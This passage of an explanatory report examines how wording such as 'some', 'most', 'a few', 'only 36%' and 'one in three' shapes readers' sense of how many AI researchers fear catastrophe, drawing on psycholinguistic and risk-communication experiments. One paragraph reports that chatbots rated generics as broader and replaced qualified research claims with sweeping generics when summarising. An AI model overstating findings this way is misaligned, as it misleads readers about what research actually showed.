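In conversation, "some researchers are worried" usually suggests that not all of them are, although in logic the sentence is true if at least one is. A helpful writer who knew that all researchers were worried would have written "all", which is more informative, so readers who see "some" presume that "all" is false. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature.

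Readers don't always take "some" to mean "not all". In a second experiment, Stateva and colleagues asked 34 English speakers to match a sentence with one of two pictures. In one picture, a character had two of six objects, and in the other, all six. People chose the picture with two objects 57% of the time for sentences with "some" and 93% of the time for sentences with "only some".

Readers learn little from inferring that "some AI researchers" means "not all", since hardly anyone believes that they all agree. Readers want to know how large the group is, and "some" barely limits it. English speakers accepted the word for shares from 3% to about 80%, so a reporter could write "some AI researchers" about the 3% in the University College London survey, the 36% in the NLP survey and the 77% in Field's.

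The circle experiment suggests that readers might still infer a little more. Van Tiel and colleagues tested models of how people choose a word. In the most successful model, each word has a sharp threshold, and people prefer words that are true, come to mind easily, and would help a listener guess the right amount. On the textbook definitions, "some" is true for any number of red circles from 1 to 432, so a listener who takes it literally has a 1 in 432 chance of guessing the exact number. "Less than half" is true for 0 to 215 circles, so the chance is 1 in 216. When 156 circles are red, "less than half" is therefore twice as informative, although "some" may come to mind more easily.

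According to this model, people use "some" mainly for small amounts because better words are available for large ones. A reader can therefore guess that a writer who chose "some" had no evidence for "most". The guess depends on the writer knowing the size of the group and wanting to be informative, but a cautious journalist may write "some" without having checked any survey.

"Some" also changes meaning in translation. The acceptable range for its French, German and Slovenian equivalents stopped just short of 50%. In the picture test, French speakers took "quelques" to mean "not all" 92% of the time. An English report that "some researchers" hold a view could describe a majority, but readers of a French translation would probably think of a minority.

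### "Most" and the bare majority

The textbook definition of "most" is "more than half". The linguist Martin Hackl argued in 2009 that the two expressions have the same threshold, 50%, even though people use different methods to check whether each one applies. Stephanie Solt's studies of written English, including one from 2016, found that writers use "more than half" for shares close to 50% and "most" for clearly larger ones.

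Both findings can be right, because a word can be true of cases where people rarely use it. Sarafoglou and colleagues showed people a percentage and asked for "true" or "false" answers. The answers changed at 50% for "more than half" and only slightly higher, at 53%, for "most", though the boundary for "most" was blurrier. In *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent*, Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues also found that people differ in what they mean by "most", but not in what they mean by "more than half".

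People who choose their own words seem to have larger shares in mind. Van Tiel and colleagues mention 75% as a plausible typical value for "most". In their experiment, people wrote "most" much more often than "more than half" or "the majority", even though all three are true of the same pictures. The team's explanation is that "most" comes to mind more easily. A reader who sees "most" without a number can't tell whether it means 55% or 90%.

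This matters for several of the survey results:

- In 2023, 51% of those who answered AI Impacts' control question gave at least a 10% chance. "Most" is literally true, but many people would reject the word for a share this close to half. "About half" is safer.
- 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most readers would accept "most" if they saw the figure, but without it they might imagine a larger majority.
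- 64% of those who took a side in the NLP survey disagreed. "Most disagreed" is correct by any of the measurements above. But a reader who takes "most" to mean three quarters will conclude that only a quarter agreed, when in fact more than a third did.

### "AI researchers fear"

Headlines often leave out the quantifier, as when a Digital Journal headline in November 2026 began "AI researchers sound alarm". Linguists call unquantified statements about a whole category "generics". Generics allow exceptions, so "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true even though the vast majority of mosquitoes don't carry it.

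Writers and readers can understand a generic statement, such as "AI researchers fear a catastrophe", differently. In 2010, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues told people about imaginary animals and found that they accepted generic statements even when far fewer than all the animals had a trait. But people who were given the generic statement first assumed that nearly all the animals had the trait. If people interpret statements about researchers the same way, a writer who has seen a figure of 36% could find the statement about AI researchers acceptable, while a reader who hasn't seen the figure could take it to mean close to 100%.

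Generics are also common in science. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues reported in 2019 that psychologists often describe their results in generics, even when the results come from small or unusual samples. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), an experiment DeJesus also worked on, used 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each person saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense ("reduced") and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

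On average, ratings were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for generics and 0.30 points lower for hedged statements, which are modest differences. Psychologists also rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Scientists who write generics may therefore expect readers to interpret them more narrowly than readers actually do.

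People found past-tense statements very slightly more credible than generic ones. They found hedged statements less credible. A survey result such as "36% of respondents agreed" is in the past tense and also makes clear whom it describes, so it should seem at least as credible as "AI researchers believe".

These conclusions concerned medical treatments and human behaviour, not the opinions of experts. Readers know that experts disagree, so they may be less likely to take "AI researchers" to mean nearly all of them. But they may also know too little about the field to doubt that it means nearly all. To test this, an experimenter could show people the sentence "AI researchers fear a catastrophe" and ask what percentage of researchers they think it describes.

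Chatbots may spread generics further. Peters and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are no longer leading models, and both rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did. When asked for the best way to report a result, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Earlier studies found that chatbots often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarise research. Someone who asks a chatbot about an AI survey could therefore read that "researchers fear" something when the original gave a percentage.

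### Words, numbers or both?

In 1990, Ido Erev and Brent Cohen studied forecasts about basketball games and found that most people preferred to give their own forecasts in words but receive other people's as numbers. One reason people use terms such as "likely" and "possible" is that they often don't know the exact figure, according to *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*.

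The explanation applies only partly to survey results. A journalist who has the survey knows exactly what share of respondents agreed. The share among all researchers is uncertain, but "many" expresses this poorly. Readers can't tell from it whether the true share might be 26% or 46%, and it leaves out the one figure the survey established. "About a third of those who answered" avoids false precision and still gives readers an amount.

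Another option is to print the number beside the word. The best-known tests of this concern reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The reports use officially defined terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from these reports. Even with the definitions at hand, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official ones when the sentence itself included the numerical range. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, also found that adding the numbers helped.

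IPCC terms describe how likely something is, not how large a group is. "Likely" also has an official numerical definition, which a number in brackets can repeat, while "many" has none. In "many researchers (36%)", the number gives the group's size rather than defining "many", which becomes the writer's comment that 36% is a lot. Readers who see both can disagree with the comment, which is an advantage over seeing "many" alone. But readers who trust the writer may take the word as a hint about how to feel about the number.

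In 2015, Teresa Myers and colleagues tested statements telling American adults how far climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Those who read a number gave higher estimates of the agreement than those who read a description in words. The true figure was close to 100%, so the number corrected estimates that were too low. A figure like 36% could instead lower people's estimates, especially if they would otherwise have taken "AI researchers fear" to mean nearly all of them.

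## What do "only", "more than" and "as many as" add to a number?

Writers often add words to a number, as in "only 36%", "more than a third" or "as many as half". These words can narrow the amount, suggest what amount the writer expected, or both. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen introduced the term directionality for a related feature of words such as "possible" and "uncertain". Applied to groups of people, it refers to whether a wording tends to draw attention to those who have a property or to those who lack it.

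### "Few" and "a few"

"A few researchers are worried" and "few researchers are worried" describe similar amounts. In a 1996 experiment, people estimated that "a few" means about 15% of a group and "few" about 13%. But readers will probably think of reasons to worry after reading "a few" and reasons not to after reading "few".

Moxey (1986), in *A Psychological Investigation of the Use and Interpretation of English Quantifiers*, asked 640 people to complete one sentence each. The sentences began with a statement such as "Few MPs were at the meeting" or "A few football fans were at the match", followed by one of a full stop, "and", "but" or "because", and then "they". People then ticked an option to show whom they had meant by "they". The table shows how many of the 40 people in each condition meant those who were absent.

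| Opening words | "because" | Full stop | "but" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 34 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Very few | 36 | 29 | 10 | 4 |
| A few | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a few | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When a sentence with "few" ended in a full stop, most people continued by writing about the absent MPs or fans, whom the sentence had not mentioned. Nobody did this when the sentence had "a few" instead. The difference was even larger when people had to continue from the word "because". After "few", they explained why so many had stayed away, and after "a few", they explained why some had come.

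The small amount can't explain the difference between "few" and "a few", because both describe small amounts. Moxey argues that "few" suggests someone expected more, so readers look for a reason why there weren't more. Sanford, Moxey and Paterson (1996), in *Attentional Focusing with Quantifiers in Production and Comprehension*, found the same kind of difference among expressions for proportions from nearly 0% to nearly 100% of a group.

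Some linguists object that "they" may refer to football fans in general, not to the absent ones. Moxey and Sanford (1997), in *Supposition and Focus with Negative Quantifiers*, reply that people who read that "not quite all" of the fans went to the game also wrote that "they" watched on television. This would make no sense as a statement about fans in general, because nearly all of them were at the game.

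Readers' expectations can weaken the difference between "few" and "a few". Poirier, Upadhyay and Klin (2025), in *Complement set focus after positive quantifiers*, gave 75 students the last line of a story and asked them to write the three sentences before it. When the last line began with "few", the students' stories explained why the number wasn't larger 55% of the time, compared with 29% for "a few" and 4% for "many". In another experiment, students read that "a few" pupils had got into a college-level course. They then read a sentence about the rejected pupils faster if the story had led them to expect many successes. A reader who thinks nearly all AI researchers fear a catastrophe might therefore take even "a few researchers are worried" to mean that most are not.

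### "Possible" and "not quite certain"

Probability words also have a direction. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen describes two imaginary forecasters. One calls it "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and the other calls it "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people asked thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two thirds thought the forecaster who said "possible" was more right.

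Teigen and Wibecke Brun later tested directions by asking people to complete sentences that ended in "because". People explained why something was "possible" with reasons for it to happen, and why it was "uncertain" with reasons against. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, also reviews an experiment on how such words affect advice. People read about Marianne, a patient who was considering a controversial treatment for migraine:

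- Nearly everyone recommended the treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help.
- A third recommended it when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help.
- 58% recommended it when they read only a numerical probability.

Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%, so the difference in advice came mainly from the direction of the words. Numbers have a weaker direction. When people completed sentences such as "The team has a 30% chance of success, because", they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. For bad outcomes, they mostly gave reasons for the outcome even when its probability was below 30%. A bare "36% of researchers" may thus draw attention to the researchers who are worried, but probably less strongly than "a few" does.

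The direction of a probability word can also change people's estimates of how many experts agree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 800 British adults one of four IPCC forecasts and asked how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it.

| Forecast about warming of 3 °C | Average estimate of scientists who agree |
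|---|---|
| It is "unlikely" that warming will reach it | 42 |
| There is a "small probability" that warming will reach it | 59 |
| There is a "10–33% probability" that warming will reach it | 62 |
| It is "likely" that warming will not reach it | 40 |

The four groups were about equally concerned, although a later experiment found more concern after "a small probability" than after "unlikely". In that experiment, the wording had no clear effect on perceived agreement when the forecast assumed high emissions. Juanchich and colleagues think prior expectations explain this, because the wording mattered less when a forecast went beyond what people already expected.

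The median respondent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A journalist reporting this has the same choice of words, and could write that researchers consider the outcome "unlikely" or that they see "a small chance" of it. If the climate results carry over, readers of "unlikely" would assume less agreement among AI researchers than readers of "a small chance", even though neither wording states what share of researchers agree.

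### "More than a third" and "less than half"

A reporter can describe the 36% in the NLP survey as "more than a third", "fewer than four in ten" or "less than half". Psychologists call these single-bound statements because each gives only one limit. "More than a third" would also be true of 90%, and "less than half" would also be true of 2%.

Readers normally assume a much narrower range than these phrases literally allow. Teigen argues that a climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees" probably expects something like 1.7, because a helpful speaker who expected 4 degrees would have named a higher limit. By the same reasoning, readers might take "more than a third" to mean 35% or 38%, and "less than half" to mean 45%. "Less than half" could therefore make readers imagine a larger share than "more than a third" does, while suggesting that the share is disappointingly small.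 The forecaster's "not quite certain" similarly implied a high probability but drew attention to the chance of failure.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, tested how the direction of such limits affects readers. They asked people why a glacier had an "over 30%" or an "under 50%" chance of shrinking to half its size. People who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons for the melting, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons it would slow down. People also thought "possible" better described chances above a limit and "uncertain" better described chances below one.

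Words like "above" and "below" can also suggest a trend. People who hear that tomorrow's temperature will be "above" a certain figure expect it to be warmer than today, and those who hear "below" expect it to be colder. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, down from 48% the year before. Describing the 2023 share as "more than a third" is correct, but it could suggest that concern had grown.

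Readers also draw conclusions about the speaker's opinion. If between 100 and 150 students attend a lecture, "more than 100" suggests a crowd and "less than 150" suggests empty seats. Two speakers seem to disagree more when one gives a lower limit and the other an upper limit than when both give the same kind, even if their estimates are compatible. So if one newspaper reports "more than a third" and another "fewer than four in ten", readers could think the newspapers disagree about a survey result that both have reported correctly.

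"More than" is a weaker sign of how the writer sees a number than "less than" is, because writers use it by default. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) found that "more than" was far more common than "less than" with comparable amounts of money, distances and lengths of time, except when the numbers were very small. A count of percentages in Google News in 2020 found "more than" across the whole range, while "less than" occurred mainly with low percentages. A writer may describe 36% as "more than a third" simply because a third is the nearest familiar fraction. "Fewer than four in ten" is less usual, so it gives readers more reason to think that the writer finds 36% low.

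The choice of phrase also depends on what was said before. In *Is guilt 'likely' or 'not certain'?*, Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) asked people how a criminal profiler would describe a suspect's probability of guilt. People expected positive phrases, such as "likely", after an upward revision and negative ones, such as "not certain", after a downward revision. They expected the same when one speaker corrected another's estimate. Similarly, a fact-checker who answers "less than half" to the claim that half of all AI researchers fear extinction may just be correcting a number, but someone who sees only the reply could think the fact-checker wants to play down the danger.

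### A range from 38% to 51%

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. A writer could defend all of these summaries:

- At least 38% of respondents
- As many as half of respondents
- No more than about half of respondents

"At least 38%" gives the bottom of the range and suggests that the share is large. Readers will probably imagine a figure close to 38%, so they may not expect that the share was over half on one question. The phrase can also sound like a guarantee about the whole field, though the true share could be lower because of nonresponse bias.

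"As many as half" and "no more than about half" both give the top of the range, but "as many as" makes half sound like a lot, while "no more than" makes it sound like a modest limit. Both phrases leave out the 38% that another question produced.

"As many as" probably works much like "can" in Teigen's research on batteries. People saw test results in which batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and completed sentences about how long a battery "will" or "can" last. They typically answered 1.5 hours for "will" and 3.5 hours for "can", even when only 5% to 10% of the batteries had lasted 3.5 hours. Someone told only that a battery can last 3.5 hours doesn't learn how long a typical one lasts. Similarly, "as many as half" can describe the highest of several results without indicating how unusual that result is.

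Giving both ends of the range avoids this problem but can create another. A range can cover several different values, such as ticket prices, or express uncertainty about a single value, such as the distance between two cities. "Between 38% and 51%" is the first kind, because each question had its own result. Readers who don't know this may think that researchers tried to measure one share but could not get a precise figure.

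### "Only 3%" and "a full third"

Some modifiers leave the amount unchanged. "Only 3%" is the same share as "3%", but "only" shows that the writer considers it small. The table lists separately what each modifier adds about the amount and what reference point it suggests.

| Wording | Survey result | What the modifier adds about the amount | How the share compares with the suggested reference point |
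|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third | 36% | It is above 33.3% | Larger, though this is a weak hint |
| Fewer than four in ten | 36% | It is below 40% | Smaller |
| Nearly half | 47% | It is slightly below 50% | Larger |
| As many as half | 38% to 51% | The highest result is about 50% | Larger |
| No more than about half | 38% to 51% | The highest result is about 50% | Smaller |
| Only 3% | 3% | Nothing | Smaller |
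| A full third | 36% | It reaches a third without rounding up | Larger |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The experiments on single bounds support the rows for "more than" and "fewer than", though they dealt mostly with probabilities and quantities such as prices. For "nearly", Moxey and Sanford group "nearly all" with "many" as expressions after which people write about those who have the property. "Not quite all" has the opposite effect. Calling 47% "nearly half" therefore probably draws attention to the worried researchers, while calling it "not quite half" draws attention to the others. The rows for "as many as" and "a full" are based on ordinary English usage.

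The best evidence on "only" comes from Moxey, who had people continue sentences about "a few" or "only a few" being present. When the sentence ended with a full stop, people treated "only a few" much like "a few", and 2 out of 40 wrote about those who were absent. When it ended with "because", 24 did, compared with 2 for "a few". So "only" may not make readers think of the people left out straight away, but it changes what they think needs explaining. If an article reports that "only 3%" are worried and then gives reasons, readers will probably expect to learn why the other 97% are not. Moxey tested "only" with "a few", not with a percentage, so the effect could be weaker when readers have an exact figure.

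"Only" and "a full" can both be fair comments on the same result. A writer can reasonably answer the claim that nobody who works on AI fears a catastrophe with "a full third found one plausible", or the claim that most researchers fear one with "only 36% found one plausible". Without the earlier claim, readers have to guess what the writer is comparing the share with.

Readers can easily misjudge the 3% in the University College London survey. It looks tiny next to the 38% to 51% from AI Impacts, but the London team asked respondents for their one greatest worry, and the most common answer, malicious use, received 10.6%. Existential risk came up about a third as often, a much smaller gap than "only 3%" suggests.

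## Does "one in three" sound like more than "33 percent"?

A writer can turn the 36% in the NLP survey into a fraction ("one in three"), a rate ("36 in 100") or a count ("118 researchers"). The fraction rounds the figure down slightly, while the rate and the count keep the amount but may still make it feel larger or smaller. Psychologists have studied how wording changes the way an amount feels mostly with medical risks.

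### Rounding

"More than a third" is true of the survey's 36% result but sets no upper limit. "One in three" means 33.3%, which understates the result by about 2.7 points, and reading "nearly four in ten" as 40% overstates it by 4 points. Both errors are smaller than the survey's margin of error of about 5 points, so rounding does little harm when a report covers one survey.

Rounding can do more harm when a report compares two surveys. In 2023, 38% of AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, 2 points above the NLP survey's 36%. A writer who uses "one in three" for the NLP survey and "nearly four in ten" for AI Impacts makes the gap look like almost 7 points. Using "more than a third" for both hides the gap.

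"One in X" is especially coarse for large shares. No whole number lies between two and three, so writers have to round any share between 33.3% and 50% to "one in three" or "one in two."

| Result | Share | Closest "one in X" | Error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey, catastrophe plausible | 36% | One in three | 2.7 points too low |
| AI Impacts 2023, extremely bad outcome | 38% | One in three | 4.7 points too low |
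| AI Impacts 2023, hundred-year question | 41% | One in three | 7.7 points too low |
| AI Impacts 2023, plain question | 47% | One in two | 3 points too high |
| AI Impacts 2023, control question | 51% | One in two | 1 point too low |

In this format, 36% and 41% both round to one in three, while 47% rounds to one in two. The 5-point gap between the first two disappears, and the 6-point gap between 41% and 47% grows to almost 17. Small shares don't have this problem. The 3.4% who named existential risk in the University College London survey is about one in 29, and one in 30 is only 0.1 points lower.

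Readers who compare two surveys must also do some arithmetic. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence from health research that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as "36 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, add that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. "36 in 100 and 38 in 100" should therefore be easier to compare than "one in three and two in five". Percentages are still reasonable, since people in one large study answered questions about differences better from percentages than from rates.

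Decimals rarely help. In another large study that Ancker and colleagues review, people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each extra digit. An early version of the AI Impacts abstract gave 51.4% for the control question. With 661 respondents, the margin of error is almost 4 points, so the ".4" added no useful information about researchers in general.

### The 1-in-X effect

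People tend to judge a chance as larger when they read it as "1 in X" than when they read it with bigger numbers. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, first tested this on 63 women at an Italian maternity ward. The women read that a traveller's risk of catching malaria in Kenya was either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000", both equal to 0.5%. Those who read "1 in 200" thought the risk was higher and worried more about it (5.2 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). The two groups thought malaria itself equally severe.

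Later experiments in the series changed the ratios and the topics. Each person saw only one wording.

| Topic | First wording and average rating | Second wording and average rating | Points on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1000: 3.1 | 7 |
| Hepatitis A | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1000: 2.9 | 7 |
| Down syndrome | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 | 11 |
| Down syndrome | 1 in 10: 7.4 | 10 in 100: 5.6 | 11 |
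| Down syndrome | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 | 7 |
| Domestic violence in Peru | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 | 7 |

The wording made a clear difference only when the first number was 1. The last row is the most relevant to the AI surveys, because 40% is close to 36%. It suggests that "two in five researchers" would sound no larger than "40 in 100 researchers". "One in three" does start with 1, but these experiments tested no "1 in X" ratio above 10%, so applying the effect to a third is a guess. If it does apply, "one in three" might sound about as large as "two in five", although it is almost 7 points smaller.

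These ratings alone can't show whether "1 in 10" exaggerates a chance or "10 in 100" plays it down, so Pighin and colleagues gave some people a picture of the risk along with the words. With the picture, the ratings were 5.9 for "1 in 10" and 6.0 for "10 in 100". Both are close to the 5.6 that "10 in 100" received without a picture, so "1 in 10" probably exaggerates the chance. *1-in-X bias*, which reports five experiments with 975 adults, reaches the same conclusion.

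The effect is smaller than it first seemed. In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) ran five new experiments, three of which found no statistically significant difference. Combining their results with the earlier ones gave 11 comparisons with 1,131 people and an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader of "1 in X" would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other wording about 62% of the time. The effect is still larger than the average of 0.26 for attribute framing between 1997 and 2003.

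The format can also change what people do with their own money. In Pighin, Bogani and colleagues' *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (2023), participants received £1 and could either give up 5 pence or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than as "5 in 100". The same happened when the sure loss was 6 pence, which made the lottery the better bet. At 7 pence, the wording no longer mattered. So the format seems to affect close decisions but have little influence when one option is clearly better.

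### When bigger numbers feel bigger

Other experiments have found the opposite. In 1994, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people money for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl held 10 beans, one of them red, and the other held 100, nine of them red. According to *Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022), people knew that the small bowl gave them a better chance (10% against 9%) but still felt more likely to win with the large one, an effect psychologists call ratio bias.

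Kimihiko Yamagishi found something similar in 1997 with causes of death. People judged a death rate of 1,286 in 10,000 as more dangerous than one of 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as high. Pighin and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. People learned the denominator only once, at the start of a session, and then judged one cause of death after another, so they may have stopped paying attention to it.

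Ratio bias would make "5 in 1000" sound larger than "1 in 200", while the 1-in-X effect does the reverse. Pighin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet worked out when each effect is stronger. One likely factor is whether people can compare two ratios. People choosing between the bowls could see both, while people in the 1-in-X experiments usually saw only one ratio. Newspaper readers are closer to the second group, because they normally see one figure for a survey.

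It also matters whether readers see the denominator next to the numerator. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, Price and Matthews (2009) showed people chances of 10% or 30% with denominators from 10 to 1,000. When people saw both numbers, the size of the numbers made no detectable difference. Jie found the same for "1 in 10,000", "10 in 100,000" and "100 in 1,000,000". Only numerators of 10,000 or more raised the perceived risk, and only slightly. A writer can therefore probably choose between "36 in 100" and "360 in 1,000" without changing how large the share feels.

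### "36 in 100" and "36%"

In a 2000 study by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, clinicians judged a psychiatric patient to be more dangerous when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would cause harm than when they read that 10% would. This may be because people imagine individual violent patients when they read "10 out of 100" but not when they read "10%".

Later evidence is mixed. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed health research published up to 2020. It found strong evidence that "1 in X" makes a chance seem larger than other number formats do, with 16 findings for the effect and 6 against. But it also found strong evidence that percentages and rates per 100 make a chance seem equally large. None of the five direct comparisons showed a difference.

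Two newer studies contradict the second conclusion. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 2021 British study that tested chances of up to 20%, found that people saw a chance as 11 percentage points riskier when they read it as "X in 100" than as a percentage, and 30 points riskier when they read it as "1 in X". In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects more likely when they read rates instead of percentages in three of four scenarios. So "36 in 100 researchers" and "36% of researchers" may not feel the same to readers. The review and the British study both found that "1 in X" has the stronger effect.

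### Why would the format matter?

One explanation is denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the first number in a ratio and give too little weight to the second. It fits the findings on jelly beans and causes of death, but it can't explain the 1-in-X effect, because someone who ignored the denominators would find 5 in 1000 more frightening than 1 in 200.

Another explanation is that people can easily picture a single person. In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, Savadori and Pighin (2025) found that people rated "1 in X" ratios as easier to visualise and said examples came to mind more easily. Ratios that began with 3 had no such advantage. But people did not recall examples any faster, and the effect remained when they first had to imagine a group. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from people's reports about their own thinking.

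Pighin and colleagues also suggested in 2011 that "1 in X" helps people see themselves, or someone else, as the one affected. A patient who reads "1 in 10" may think "that could be me", but a newspaper reader has no reason to think that about one in three researchers being worried. The effect should therefore mostly disappear for shares of experts if it depends on seeing oneself as the person affected. It could survive if it depends on how easily people picture one person among a few, since three researchers are as easy to picture as three patients.

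The effect of the "1 in X" format may also shrink or reverse as a share grows, if a finding by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) holds more widely. In *From numerical to empathy*, they asked 60 health workers what guaranteed sum they would value as much as each of various gambles. Compared with "X in 100", "1 in X" made them overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. The evidence is weak because the study was small and "1 in X" can't express a chance above 50% unless X is a fraction, which would look odd in any format test.

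Being good with numbers doesn't seem to protect people much from these effects. Sirota and colleagues found that more numerate people were as susceptible to the 1-in-X effect as others. The people who preferred the large bowl of jelly beans did so even though they knew the odds. Pighin and colleagues found no effect among 56 doctors, who rated the malaria risk 4.5 on average in both formats. But with so few doctors, the results were also compatible with a difference of up to 0.7 points either way, the size of the effect among the maternity patients.

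### From a patient's risk to a share of experts

The experiments above concern the chance that something happens, usually something bad and usually to a patient. The share of researchers who find a catastrophe plausible measures opinion instead. Unlike a larger chance of malaria, which is worse news for a traveller, a larger share of worried researchers is bad news only if readers also trust the researchers' judgement. A format could therefore make the share feel larger without making AI seem more dangerous.

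The Making Numbers Meaningful project, which produced the reviews by Ancker and colleagues and by Benda and colleagues, searched only for studies of health information, so it would have missed any experiment that used opinion polls. Its findings are the best available guide to how strong the evidence for each effect is in health, and a reasonable basis for guessing how people interpret "one in three researchers".

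| Comparison in health studies | Grade of the evidence | How large the chance seems |
|---|---|---|
| "1 in X" or other number formats | Strong | Larger with "1 in X" |
| Percentages or rates per 100 | Strong | No difference |
| A picture of only the people affected, or of everyone | Strong | Larger when the picture leaves out the others |
| A grid showing everyone, or a number | Strong | Smaller with the grid |
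| A bar chart or a grid | Moderate | Larger with the bar chart |
| More digits after the decimal point | Weak | Larger with more digits |
| A pie chart or a number | Insufficient | Unclear, with one finding of no difference |

The grades describe how credible and consistent the findings are, not how large the effects are. The two "strong" grades for picture comparisons look generous, because nearly half of the findings behind each showed no difference. The link to behaviour is weaker still, and "1 in X" was the only number format with at least moderate evidence of changing what people do or intend to do about their health.

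### Charts and rows of figures

Designers often draw survey results as an icon array, a grid of small figures in which some have a different colour. For the NLP survey, a designer could draw 100 figures and colour 36, which would show the researchers who disagreed as well as those who agreed. Drawing only the 36 would probably make the share look larger, since readers would have to imagine the other 64.

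In the studies that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, it made no difference whether the icons were people or plain blocks, or whether the coloured ones were grouped or scattered across the grid. Adding a full grid to "36 in 100" should barely change people's impression of the chance. Adding one to "1 in X" reduced the perceived chance, which fits the experiment in which a picture removed the 1-in-X effect. Someone who wants to keep the phrase "one in three" could therefore draw three figures and colour one, although the picture would also show the share as 33%.

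A picture may not correct decisions as well as it corrects ratings. In one version of the lottery with the £1 stake, people saw every ticket in the bowl, but they still avoided the lottery more when the chance of losing was given as "1 in 20".

Pictures can help most when a number is alarming on its own and the total is huge. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes an experiment about a rare blood clot in which some participants read only that there had been six cases, while half also saw a million dots with one in red. But a grid showing a survey result, with 36 of its 100 figures coloured, doesn't look reassuringly empty.

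Pie charts are popular for showing poll results, but the health reviews offer little support for them. In one study, people answered questions about risks better when they used icon arrays, bar charts or number lines than when they used pie charts. It is unclear whether a pie chart makes a share seem larger or smaller than the number does.

### Counts without a denominator

Writers can also report survey results as counts, but counts depend on the size of the sample. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is almost nine times the 118 who agreed in the NLP survey, although the shares are similar, at 38% and 36%.

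For a survey, a reader can look up the number of respondents and calculate the share. Open letters often give no total to divide by. Time described the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk as company heads and "hundreds" of other AI scientists and experts, and "hundreds" is as hard to turn into a share as "many". In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was presented as a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The website lists signatories with their employers and often their job titles, but not how many people those companies employ.

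Fortune (2026) quoted a campaigner who found it striking that "so many staff" had come together. The number of signatories was 1,134 on 28 July, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that it had passed 1,200 two days later, and Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 in early August. The additional signatures aren't evidence that more people had come to agree.

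Calculating a share requires the size of each company, and some of those figures are available. In February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), which covered a different letter, reported that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000. More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed that letter. Google had about four times as many signers, but the share who signed was at least about five times as high at OpenAI (more than 0.4% against roughly 0.08%).

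The same headcounts give a rough result for the July statement:

- akrolsmir counted 330 signers from OpenAI. If the company still had fewer than 10,000 employees, that is more than 3.3%.
- The 191 signers from Google are about 0.1% of Alphabet's staff. Most of those employees don't build AI models, though. If 5,000 of them did (an invented number), and all the signers were among them, the share would be 3.8%, which is 40 times as high.
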